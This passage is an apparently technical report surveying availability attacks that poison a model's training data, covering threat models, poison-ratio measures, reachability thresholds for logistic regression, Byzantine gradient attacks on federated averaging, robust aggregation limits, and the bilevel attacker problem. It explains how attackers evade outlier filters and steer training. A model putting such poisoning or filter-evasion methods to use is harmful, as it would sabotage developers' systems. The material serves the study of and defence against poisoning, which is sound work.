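# Availability attacks that make a neural network useless through training-data poisoning: what has and has not been demonstrated

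## What counts as a useless model, and what the attacker knows and controls

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds false examples or alters genuine ones, so that the trained model is worse than its developers intended or different in some way that suits the attacker. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the model as a whole useless for its ordinary job. The term "availability" comes from computer security, where a service is available if its legitimate users can access it when they need it.

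Poisoning research began with availability attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) traces them back to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Two years later, another group poisoned spam filters by putting long runs of words from legitimate mail into spam messages. Filters that learned from those messages blocked more legitimate mail. Neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition and language systems, have been more resistant. For years, poison mixed into clean data only partly reduced their accuracy, while attackers who could interfere with the training process itself could make them useless.

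Whether poisoned data alone can make a model useless depends on what counts as useless and on what the attacker is allowed to know and do. Researchers differ on both. The same term can mean a ten-point drop in accuracy in one paper and total collapse in another.

### How a classifier learns

Most of the experiments concern classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, usually written θ. The developer starts from random weights, shows the network labelled examples and scores each answer with a loss function L, which is small when the network gives the right label with confidence and large when it gives a wrong one. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so a small step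 the opposite way lowers the loss.

Working out the gradient over every example before every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a small random batch of B examples, averages their gradients and takes a step:

θ(next) = θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a run often lasts dozens of epochs. Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, keeps running averages of recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradients. A sudden huge gradient therefore moves the weights much less under Adam than under SGD.

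Poison does its work through the average. If a share α of the batch is poisoned, the step follows

(1 − α) · (mean clean gradient) + α · (mean poisoned gradient)

At α = 1%, the poisoned gradient would have to be 99 times as large as the clean one and point in exactly the opposite direction just to cancel it. An attacker who controls few training points therefore needs either very large gradients or an effect that adds up over many training steps.

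The shape of the loss also matters. For simple models such as logistic regression, the loss is convex, meaning that it forms a single bowl when plotted against the weights. Training moves toward the bottom from any starting point, so an attacker can work out in advance where a given set of poisoned data will lead. The loss of a neural network is non-convex and has many valleys, and the one where training ends depends on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, observed that existing attacks worked best on convex models and were much less adequate against deep networks, partly because their mathematics assumed convexity and partly because they took too long to compute.

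Developers judge a trained classifier by its test accuracy, the share of examples outside its training data that it labels correctly. Nearly all of this research uses two small public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Using clean training data, Lu and colleagues got 92.35% test accuracy on MNIST with logistic regression and 99.13% with a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached 69.44% and ResNet-18, a deeper standard design, reached 94.95%.

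### Availability, targeted and backdoor attacks

Availability poisoning degrades a model's answers on all inputs. Researchers often call it indiscriminate poisoning when the attacker works by adding data. A targeted attack instead makes the model fail on one or a few chosen inputs and work normally otherwise. A backdoor attack plants a response to a trigger, a pattern the attacker can add to any input later. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that reads stop signs as speed limits once someone puts a yellow sticker on them. NIST classifies both targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity violations, because the system stays in service and gives wrong answers where the attacker wants them.

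Unlike a backdoor attacker, who needs the model to appear to work normally, an availability attacker cannot hide the result for long, since anyone who measures test accuracy will see the damage. Cinà and colleagues point out that this limits where the attack makes sense. A customer who pays an outside firm to train a model will test it on delivery, and a ruined model would fail. The likely victims are developers who collect data from untrusted sources and then train a model, or fine-tune an existing one, themselves. The attack can deprive them of a working model and the money they spent on training. It is much less likely to deceive them into deploying a broken model, unless the system retrains itself on live data without anyone monitoring it.

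### The standard for "useless"

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines an availability attack as one that leaves the model "plainly unusable", and treats chance-level accuracy as the mark of a complete one. Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two. In this report, a classifier likewise counts as useless when its test accuracy falls to chance or close to it.

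Calling a model useless only when its accuracy falls to chance is a strict standard. A model can lose all practical value well above chance, and nobody would deploy a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right 30% of the time. But chance level means the same thing on every dataset, while any higher threshold depends on the job. An accuracy of 86% might be enough for sorting holiday photographs but far too low for reading cheques.

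Many authors use the word "availability" more loosely. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present what they call availability attacks on a simple network trained on MNIST. They added 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 genuine ones. After five epochs, most of the poisoned networks scored about 86–88%, against about 96% for the clean one. That is a large effect for so few images, though they ran each condition only once and note that longer training might repair the damage. The attack impaired the model, but its accuracy remained far too high to count as useless by the chance-level standard.

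Delaying training is a different kind of harm, and Bouaziz and colleagues treat such "slow-down" attacks separately. These attacks can be expensive for the owner of a large model even if the model turns out well in the end. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues use "availability" to mean the time and effort that training takes, and put a loss of accuracy under integrity. NIST also uses "availability" for attacks that make a finished model slow or power-hungry to run. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses "denial of service" more narrowly, for the special case in which the attacker tries to stop the model from converging on its training data at all.

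Whether a model counts as useless can also depend on when its accuracy is measured. The attacker of Shumailov and colleagues neither adds nor alters data, and controls only the order in which the model sees genuine examples. During the first epoch, the attacker observes the batches and trains a small stand-in network on them, then uses the stand-in's loss to rank the examples and feeds them to the victim in a harmful order. A ResNet-18 that would have reached 90.51% on CIFAR-10 performed near chance in almost every later epoch. The results list accuracies of 26–31% for these runs because they report each model's best epoch, which was the first, before the reordering began. A developer who saved the weights after every epoch and kept the best set would have had a model with about 30% accuracy, but the final weights would have been useless. Bouaziz and colleagues chose the test that is harder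 on the attacker and scored each model with its best weights, as judged on a separate validation set.

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), the attacker prepares a model over a series of updates so that one final batch cuts its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 27.66%. The model is then useless by most practical standards, though its accuracy is still well above the 10% expected from random guessing. The figure was measured right after the final batch, so lasting damage needs separate evidence.

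### What the attacker knows

Attackers can be ranked by how much they know. The least informed attacker knows nothing about the model or its data. The next knows the training data, and the one after that also knows the architecture (the network's layout) and the training procedure. A better-informed attacker also sees the current weights as training goes on. An omniscient attacker sees all of this and every honest update, meaning every gradient that the clean data produce at each step.

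Security researchers divide this scale into three levels: black-box for little or no knowledge, white-box for full knowledge and gray-box for everything in between. Definitions of full knowledge differ, however, in a way that matters a great deal for neural networks. A white-box attacker in the NIST taxonomy knows the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). This attacker can train a copy of the victim's model, but the victim starts from other random weights and may reach a different minimum of the loss. The white-box attacker in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also knows the value of every weight at every iteration, and so does not have to guess how the victim's training will go.

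Lu and colleagues sort indiscriminate attacks into three levels by what the attacker knows. At the first level, the attacker has only the training data. At the second, which they use in their experiments, the attacker also knows the target model and the training procedure. At the third, "perfect knowledge", the attacker has the test data as well, which they consider often unrealistic because test sets tend to be proprietary. Even a perfect-knowledge attacker does not follow the victim's weights during training, whereas the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' work does, but without having the test data.

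Attackers can make up for some gaps in their knowledge. One who cannot see the model can train a surrogate and hope that poison made for the surrogate also harms the victim, a property called transferability. One who cannot see the clean batches can use an auxiliary dataset, a separate collection from the same source. Bouaziz and colleagues give their attacker the current weights and the update rule but hide the clean batch, so the attacker estimates the clean gradient from auxiliary data.

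### What the attacker controls

The weakest form of control over data is one-time injection. The attacker prepares poisoned points before training, adds them to the clean data and cannot change the data afterwards. Someone who plants images on the web for a developer to scrape is in this position. Knowing the weights during training would not help such an attacker, because the poison is fixed before training starts.

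An attacker who can change data that the victim already holds has more control. Lu and colleagues consider this less realistic, since the attacker would have to break into the victim's database. This is more plausible when the data's owner makes the changes, as with unlearnable examples, which are images that their owner has subtly altered so that nobody can train a good model on them. In that case the whole training set may be poisoned, with no clean data left to counteract it.

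More powerful attackers stay involved while training runs. One may control the order of the examples, and another may control a live stream of data from which the model keeps learning. A per-step attacker sends new poison for every update, tailored to the model's current weights. In all these cases the learner still computes the gradients itself from data points. In a gradient attack, the attacker supplies gradients directly. The usual setting is federated learning, in which many participants compute updates on their own machines and send only the updates to a central server, so a dishonest participant can send any list of numbers.

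An attacker who sends gradients has much more freedom than one who sends data. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 adjustable values, while a gradient has one value for each weight, about 11 million in ResNet-18. Many gradients could not come from any image. An attacker who sends data has even less freedom if they must stay within a feasible set, the inputs and labels that the system would accept. For CIFAR-10, Bouaziz and colleagues define this set as images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and one of the ten valid labels. A narrower set might include only images close to a real photograph. Researchers call an attack clean-label if the attacker also can't control the labels.

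Earlier comparisons let gradient attackers act at every training step and poisoners only once, so their finding that gradient attacks were far more destructive mixed the effect of how often an attacker acts with the effect of what the attacker sends. Bouaziz and colleagues let both kinds act at every step, to isolate the effect of having to send data instead of gradients. The table below uses their two scales for comparing attacks and adds other families of attack that fit on those scales.

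| Family of attacks | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Training data | Adds wrongly labelled points, once |
| Optimised one-time injection | Training data, architecture, training procedure | Adds specially crafted points, once |
| Targeted and backdoor poisoning | Anything from nothing about the model to its weights | Adds or alters some points, usually once; a backdoor attacker also puts the trigger into later inputs |
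| Unlearnable examples | Training data, with a stand-in for the victim's model | Slightly alters every training point, once |
| Data ordering | Nothing in advance, or the current weights | The order of genuine examples during training |
| Stream poisoning | Enough about the current model to prepare it for a later batch | Batches in a live stream, over several updates |
| Per-step data poisoning | Current weights, update rule, an auxiliary dataset | New data points at every step, often within a feasible set |
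| Last-layer poisoning | Current weights, an auxiliary dataset | Inputs to the network's final layer at every step (a convex problem) |
| Gradient attack with partial knowledge | Current weights, part of the training data | Arbitrary gradients at every step |
| Omniscient gradient attack | Current weights and every honest update | Arbitrary gradients at every step |

### Two ways of counting poison

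Researchers also measure the amount of poison differently. Lu and colleagues divide the number of poisoned points by the number of clean ones. This is the added-poison ratio, ε. Bouaziz and colleagues divide by all the points in the mix, clean and poisoned together, which gives the contamination level, α. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, state how the two relate (they write λ where others write α):

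α = ε / (1 + ε), and so ε = α / (1 − α)

Suppose an attacker adds 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones in CIFAR-10. Then ε = 1,500 / 50,000 = 3%, and α = 1,500 / 51,500 = 2.9%, so the two measures nearly agree. If the attacker adds 50,000 images instead, ε is 100% and α is 50%. A "poisoning ratio of 100%" can therefore mean that half the training set is clean, if it refers to ε, or that none of it is, if it refers to α. Adding images can never bring α to 100%, because the clean ones remain. The attacker would have to alter every clean image, and ε would then have no finite value.

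Some attackers replace training data, which leaves the total unchanged. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a backdoor paper, the attacker replaces a fraction ρ of the training set. Replacing 3% of 50,000 images leaves 48,500 clean and 1,500 poisoned, so α is 3% and ε is about 3.1%. These figures are close at this level, but the learner has also lost 1,500 clean images.

Without a conversion, two percentages may describe quite different mixtures. Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that varying ratios explain some of the apparently conflicting results, because an attack that fails at a small ratio can succeed at a large one. Even a converted percentage doesn't show the size of the training set. Some earlier experimenters used only 1,000 MNIST images, so ε = 3% meant 30 poisoned points. When Lu and colleagues kept ε at 3% and enlarged the training set, the two older attacks they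 tried did less damage.

A percentage also doesn't show how often the attacker can change the poison. Suppose a model trains on 50,000 clean images per epoch for 50 epochs with α = 1%, which adds about 505 poisoned images to each epoch. If the attacker injects poison only once, those 505 images are the same in every epoch, whereas a per-step attacker supplies new ones throughout training, about 25,000 in total, each made for the model's weights at that step. Bouaziz and colleagues used a per-step attacker to reduce a network to random-level accuracy at α = 1%.

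## What mathematical proofs say about how much poison is needed

Most proofs about poisoning concern convex models, where an attacker can predict the result of training and a defender can sometimes cap the damage before any attack. Proofs about neural networks are fewer and weaker, except when the attacker can send gradients instead of data.

### Convex models

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A linear SVM computes w·x + b from an input x, weights w and an offset b, and uses the sign of the result to pick the class. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)) with labels y of +1 or −1, is zero for points far enough onto the correct side of the boundary and rises linearly for the rest. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) looked for the single extra training point that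 would most harm an SVM, assuming an attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm.

Retraining to test every candidate point would take far too long, but the attacker can use a shortcut because the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. The trained SVM satisfies a known set of equations that hold only at the minimum of this loss. When the poisoned point moves slightly, the solution must also move for the equations to keep holding. By differentiating the equations, the attacker can calculate that movement and work out which way to shift the point to raise the error. The attacker takes a small step, updates the solution and repeats. This shortcut is much less reliable for a neural network, because a small change in the data can lead training to a different minimum.

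The attack started from an image with the wrong label, such as a 7 labelled as a 1, and gradually altered its pixels. With 100 training images of two digits, one such image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the example runs. That is a large effect for ε = 1%, but the training set was very small.

In later tests, the damage varied widely between datasets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticised earlier evaluations for using tiny samples, and ran four leading attacks at ε = 3% against linear SVMs with no defence. The error rose by less than four percentage points on telling 1s from 7s or 6s from 9s, by about nine points on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, and by more than 30 on Enron, a collection of genuine and spam e-mails. The four attacks did about equally well on any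 one dataset, which suggested that the variation came from the data.

They then proved that some data are harder to poison. For two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, they worked out the best possible attack on a linear model. This attack achieves little if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker must choose from a small set of possible poison points. Digits come close to meeting these conditions, but e-mails do not because they can contain thousands of different words.

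Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already found a way to bound the damage from all possible attacks at once. Their defender deletes outliers, meaning any points outside a feasible set F, and trains on the rest. For any model θ, let

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε · (largest loss of θ on any point in F)

Suppose the defender can find a model θ for which U(θ) is small. Whatever poison the attacker adds, that model's total loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data is at most U(θ). Training on a convex loss finds the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss is also at most U(θ). Since losses are never negative, its loss on the clean data alone is at most U(θ) too. The argument relies on the approximations that losses on training and test data are similar and that the outlier filter does not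 distort the clean data much.

The same calculation produces an attack. The attacker repeatedly finds the feasible point on which the current model has the highest loss, adds it to the training data and updates the model. On the image datasets, the resulting training loss almost reached the bound, so a better attack could have raised it only slightly.

The defender in the first experiments was an "oracle" who knew the true centre of each class and removed points too far from it. Even at ε = 30%, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the test error above 4% on Dogfish or on 1s and 7s, where the guaranteed upper limits were 10% and 7% respectively. IMDB film reviews were much easier to poison. The error rose from 12% to 23% at ε = 3%, which is 750 poisoned reviews among 25,000. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked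 the film, so the attacker had many ways to get past the filter.

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. The attacker can then shift those estimates so that the filter accepts points it would otherwise have removed. At ε = 30%, this raised the error from 1% to 40% on 1s and 7s, where random guessing would give 50%, and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) later built three attacks that evaded a broad range of such filters on Enron and IMDB, and concluded that simple filters fail.

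### When a target model is reachable

In one of those three attacks, the KKT attack, the attacker first picks a harmful set of weights, the target, and then looks for poison that would make training produce it. This splits a hard problem into two easier ones and lets researchers ask precisely how much poison a given target requires.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proved that for convex models an attacker who can add enough points can get as close as desired to any target that training could produce. Their algorithm trains a model on the current mixture, finds the point on which that model's loss exceeds the target's by the most, adds the point and repeats. After T additions, the largest remaining difference in loss is at most

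(R(T) + excess clean loss of the target) / (γT)

R(T) is an error term that grows only as fast as log T under standard conditions, and γ is a constant for the given target and task. The excess clean loss measures how much worse the target does than the clean model, summed over the clean dataset. A larger dataset or a more harmful target increases this sum, so T must also grow. They also proved a lower bound on the number of points, though Lu and colleagues remark that the bound may be hard to compute even for logistic regression.

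In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues derived a condition that is much simpler to check. Let w be the target's weights. Let g(μ) be the average gradient of the loss over the clean data μ, evaluated at w, and let g(ν) be the same average over the poisoned data ν. If training comes to rest at w, the gradient over the whole mixture must be zero there:

(1 − α) · g(μ) + α · g(ν) = 0

Dividing by 1 − α and using ε = α/(1 − α) gives

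g(ν) = −g(μ) / ε

The poison must exactly cancel the gradient of the clean data at the target's weights. The target is reachable if some permitted set of poisoned points has the average gradient needed to do this. For a convex model, the gradient is zero only at a global minimum of the loss, so the condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

In least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, an attacker can reach every target at any ε above 0, even if all the poison consists of copies of one point. The loss is ½(w·x − y)² and its gradient is (w·x − y)x, so the attacker can produce any gradient by choosing x for the direction and y for the length. For example, the point x = g(μ) with the label y = w·x + 1/ε has the gradient −g(μ)/ε, as the condition requires. At ε = 0.1%, that label exceeds the target's prediction by 1,000. The attacker could use a larger input and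 a smaller gap, but one of the two has to grow as ε shrinks, and a system that rejects implausible values would block the attack.

### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression is different, because a single point has only a limited pull on the model. Take two classes, and let x̃ be the input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. The margin t = w·x̃ is positive when the target classifies the point correctly and negative when it gets the point wrong. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)) and its gradient is −x̃/(1 + e^t). Now take the dot product of the weights with this gradient, written ⟨w, g⟩, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

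⟨w, g⟩ = −t / (1 + e^t)

This number is the rate at which the point's loss rises as all the weights grow in proportion. It is positive for a misclassified point, since larger weights make the wrong answer more confident. A target that misclassifies all the clean data therefore has a positive ⟨w, g(μ)⟩. This means that training on the clean data would shrink the weights, and the poison has to offset that effect exactly.

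Poisoned points that agree with the target push the weights to grow, but only up to a limit. The expression −t/(1 + e^t) has zero slope at its minimum, where (t − 1)e^(t−1) = 1/e. Lambert's function W(z) is the number u for which u·e^u = z, so the minimum is −W(1/e) ≈ −0.278, at t = 1 + W(1/e) ≈ 1.278. At larger margins, the model already fits the point confidently, and the point's gradient fades. Making the input bigger doesn't remove this limit, because it also increases the margin.

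Since the poison can contribute at most 0.278 per point, ε · W(1/e) must be at least ⟨w, g(μ)⟩. The threshold is therefore

τ = ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e)

and no poison can produce the target w if ε is below τ. If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is negative, the threshold is zero and any amount of poison will do. When the attacker may submit any input at all, an ε of τ or more is also sufficient. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the attack that Lu and colleagues built on this condition brought accuracy from 100% to 0% only once ε had reached the threshold.

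Other losses have different thresholds. Lu and colleagues give the example of a loss that is flat for correctly classified points. Poison that the target model classifies correctly then has no gradient, and no amount of added data can produce a target model that misclassifies clean points. They caution that this loss may not be sensible for training.

A worked example shows what τ does and does not limit. Suppose that the target misclassifies every clean point by the same margin m, so that t = −m throughout. Then ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ = m/(1 + e^(−m)), and

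τ = [m / (1 + e^(−m))] / 0.278

For m = 1, the numerator is 1/1.368 = 0.731, and τ is 2.63, or 263%. For m = 0.1, the numerator is 0.1/1.905 = 0.0525, and τ is 19%. The second target is the first with all its weights divided by ten. This changes the size of every margin but not its sign, so the two models give the same label to any given input. Both have an accuracy of zero on the clean data, yet the first appears to need fourteen times as much poison as the second.

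| Margin m of the errors | Threshold τ (as ε) | The same as α | Poisoned points per 10,000 clean ones | Size of the poisoned input, relative to the average clean example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263% | 72% | about 26,300 | 1.28 times |
| 0.1 | 19% | 16% | about 1,890 | 12.8 times |
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 1.8% | about 180 | 128 times |

So τ applies only to a specific target and does not limit the harm poisoning can do. An attacker who only wants the model to give wrong answers can shrink the target until its τ falls below the available ε.

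The last column of the table shows how extreme the poison must be. In this example, the poison that just meets the threshold is the average clean example (each input multiplied by its label) with the label reversed and the input scaled up by a factor of 1.28/m. At m = 0.01, that would require an image 128 times brighter than average, which is impossible when pixels must stay between 0 and 255. If the attacker could use only exact copies of the average example with the label reversed, the condition would give ε = e^m, which is above 100% for every positive m, so the poison would have to outnumber the clean data. For this kind of attack, the feasible set (the limits on what poison the attacker can use) protects the model more than the loss function does.

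Lu and colleagues' draft had made a broader claim. In their *ICML 2023 rebuttal* to reviewers, they accepted an objection that an attack can succeed without producing any particular target weights. They added "Model-Targeted" to the title and pointed out that halving the weights lowers the threshold τ without changing any prediction. They wrote that an attacker may still be able to cause a similar drop in accuracy below the threshold.

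The *ICML 2023 rebuttal* summarises a classic result in learning theory on how much harm poisoning can do. For almost any type of classifier, there is some data distribution on which an attacker who corrupts a share η of the examples can keep the error of every learning algorithm, even one designed to resist poison, at 2η or more. But at η = 1% this guarantees an error of only 2%, and the proof uses contrived distributions with all the data at just two points.

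### Why the condition is weaker for neural networks

The last layer of a neural network is usually a linear classifier applied to features computed by earlier layers. Lu and colleagues applied their argument to this layer alone. With c classes, the constant W(1/e) becomes W((c − 1)/e), which is about 1.10 for ten classes, so for a given ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ the threshold is about a quarter of what it is for two classes. If ε is below this threshold, training on the mixture cannot converge to the target.

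An attack can meet the threshold and still fail. The poison must also cancel the clean gradients in all the earlier layers, which the threshold does not account for. Even if the poison does this, the target may be a local maximum or a saddle point instead of a minimum, because the gradient of a non-convex loss can be zero at any of these. If the target is a local minimum, training may still end at a different one. In practice, developers also stop training before the gradient reaches exactly zero, so the condition describes real networks only approximately.

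Non-convexity weakens the defender's guarantees too. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound assumes that training finds the model with the lowest total loss. They acknowledge that with a non-convex loss, an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, and the bound would no longer hold. These proofs therefore do not settle whether a small amount of one-time poison can make a neural network useless.

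The reachability condition also assumes that the poison stays fixed while the weights converge. An attacker who can change the poison at every step only needs to keep pushing the weights away from good values, without making them converge anywhere. There is a proof that this is easy for an attacker who sends gradients.

### One dishonest worker among many

In federated learning and other distributed training, a central server combines the workers' gradients into one update, usually by averaging them. Computer scientists call a worker "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way, whether through a fault or by design. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one Byzantine worker can control the average.

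Their lemma covers any rule that combines the workers' gradients V₁, …, Vₙ with fixed non-zero multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

Let U be whatever update the attacker wants, and let the attacker be worker n. The attacker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Substituting this into the rule cancels every honest term and leaves F = U, which completes the proof. For a plain average, every multiplier is 1/n, so the attacker sends n·U minus the sum of the honest gradients.

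Suppose ten workers, one of them an attacker, are training a model with two weights. The nine honest gradients average (0.2, −0.1), so they add up to (1.8, −0.9). If the attacker wants the server to use (−1, 3), it sends 10 · (−1, 3) − (1.8, −0.9) = (−11.8, 30.9). The ten gradients then add up to (−10, 30), and their average is (−1, 3). Adding more honest workers doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send a longer vector. By repeating this at every step, the attacker can move the weights anywhere, including to values that make the model perform at chance.

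The lemma needs no convexity and applies to networks of any size. But it assumes a powerful attacker, who sees every honest gradient before replying and doesn't have to find data that would produce the reply. The 0.278 limit in logistic regression shows that such data may not exist.

### Limits on robust averaging

One defence is to replace the server's average with a rule that discounts outliers. A simple rule picks the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this fails against two or more colluding workers. All but one send extreme vectors that shift the overall average, and the last sends a vector at the shifted average, which the server then picks. Their rule, Krum, scores each gradient only by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine workers, and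 uses the gradient with the lowest score.

"Machine Learning with Adversaries: Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent" proves that Krum keeps training moving in the right direction if the honest workers' gradients are accurate enough and 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of workers and f is the number that are Byzantine. With ten workers, at most three can be Byzantine. In that case, the typical noise in one honest worker's gradient must be less than about a ninth of the true gradient's length. This is hard to satisfy near the end of training, when the true gradient becomes small.

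No rule can remove the attackers' influence entirely. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its robustness coefficient κ*. This is the largest possible squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest gradients. A coefficient of zero would mean perfect protection. They show that a finite coefficient is possible only if n > 2f, and that for every rule

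κ* ≥ f / (n − 2f)

The reason is that the server cannot tell which workers are honest. Suppose that seven of ten workers send 0, three send 1, and f = 3. The seven zeros may all be honest, and since they agree perfectly, a robust rule has to output 0. But three of the zeros may instead come from attackers. The honest gradients are then four zeros and three ones, with an average of 3/7 and a variance of 12/49. The output of 0 has a squared error of 9/49, which is 3/4 of the variance, exactly f/(n − 2f). If five of the ten workers were attackers, the honest workers could all send 0 and the attackers 1, or the reverse, and no rule could tell which was the case. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular extension of Krum, has a finite coefficient.

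These limits scale with the differences among honest workers' gradients. If the gradients are nearly identical, even a large κ* allows only a small error. The bound therefore shows that a minority always retains some influence, but not that it can make every robustly trained model useless.

### Turning gradient attacks into data poisoning

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) argued in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that in some systems an attacker can achieve the same result with poisoned data alone as with a gradient attack. This was a response to critics who have called gradient attacks unrealistic because a trusted company often owns the workers' machines. The paper studies personalised federated learning, in which each of N users trains a local model θₙ on their own data while everyone shares a global model ρ. The system minimises the sum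 of all the users' losses plus a penalty for the distance between each local model and the global one, such as λ‖ρ − θₙ‖².

Their theorem concerns a target for the global model. If an attacker can bring the global model to that target by sending false gradients, then some dataset would bring it as close to the target as desired, and vice versa. The proof goes through an intermediate step in which the attacker lies about the local model:

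1. Let g be the value at which the attacker's gradients settle. Under the squared penalty, a fixed local model equal to the target minus g/(2λ) exerts exactly the same pull on the global model.
2. The attacker generates inputs, labels them with this false local model and submits them as ordinary data. With enough of them, the system learns a local model very close to the false one, and the global model follows.

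The proof assumes that every user's loss is convex, the learning rate is constant, and the attacker's gradients converge. It also assumes that the system has a property Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning, which means that users who supply enough honest data eventually get a local model as close as they like to the one that labelled those data, whatever the other users do. They proved that linear and logistic regression have this property. The attacker exploits this seemingly desirable guarantee in step 2, because the system learns a dishonest model just as faithfully as an honest one.

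The theorem shows that a suitable dataset exists but sets no limit on how large it may need to be. For linear regression, a single point is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. As with least squares, the attacker makes up for a small share of the data with extreme values. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that basic outlier detection could flag such a point, and that the attacker could instead send points of ordinary size, though the number needed grows with the square of the number of users.

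They also tried the attack on a linear classifier for MNIST, with ten honest users who held 6,000 images each. The attack aimed to make the model always wrong by having it read every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. With 2,000 poisoned images (ε = 3.3%), the global model adopted the shifted labels. Some of these images had pixel values outside the valid range. An attack using only valid images worked equally well but needed far more. The squared penalty contributed to the result, since it lets a user pull on the global model without limit. When they replaced it with the plain distance, which caps each user's pull at λ, their gradient attack failed.

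The theorem also implies that impossibility results for gradient attacks apply to data poisoning. No algorithm can guarantee a sensible global model if half or more of the users are malicious. With F malicious users out of N, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average will stay below F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest users. For three malicious users out of ten, that factor is 3/7. The result matters most for tasks such as content moderation, where honest users disagree. The error it guarantees an attacker is close to zero on tasks such as digit recognition, where honest users largely agree.

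The theorem does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex. Farhadkhani and colleagues also point out that local PAC* learning has no clear meaning for these networks. Swapping two neurons along with their connections gives different weights that compute the same function, so there is no single correct set of weights to recover from the data. They suggest that the argument still works if the earlier layers are fixed and users train only the last one, which makes the problem convex again. The attacker would then need to find an input whose features match a chosen vector, which may be possible with a generative network. Bareilles and colleagues cite this theorem and the experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues as suggesting that the equivalence extends to training on a single machine, but for networks in which every layer is trained, the support comes from the experiments.

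## Experiments that add poison to clean training data once

The proofs do not settle whether a small amount of poison, added once, can make a neural network useless, so the answer has to come from experiments. Such attacks have become much stronger since 2017, but none of those described below reduced a network's accuracy to chance by adding poison to a full set of clean training data.

### The attacker's two-level problem

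An attacker who adds data only once must predict how training will respond to it. Let C be the clean training data, P the poison and V a separate validation set that stands in for the test data. The attacker's problem is then

choose P to maximise L(V; w*), where w* is the w that minimises L(C ∪ P; w)

The attacker solves the upper level by choosing the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and the victim solves the lower level by training on it. Lu and colleagues (2022) treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply.

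The difficulty is that the poison affects the validation loss only through the trained weights. If the weights stay fixed, changing a poisoned image does nothing to the validation loss, so the obvious gradient is zero. The attacker needs to know how the trained weights w* would move if a poisoned input x changed slightly. For a smooth convex loss, the answer is

∂w*/∂x = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂w∂x

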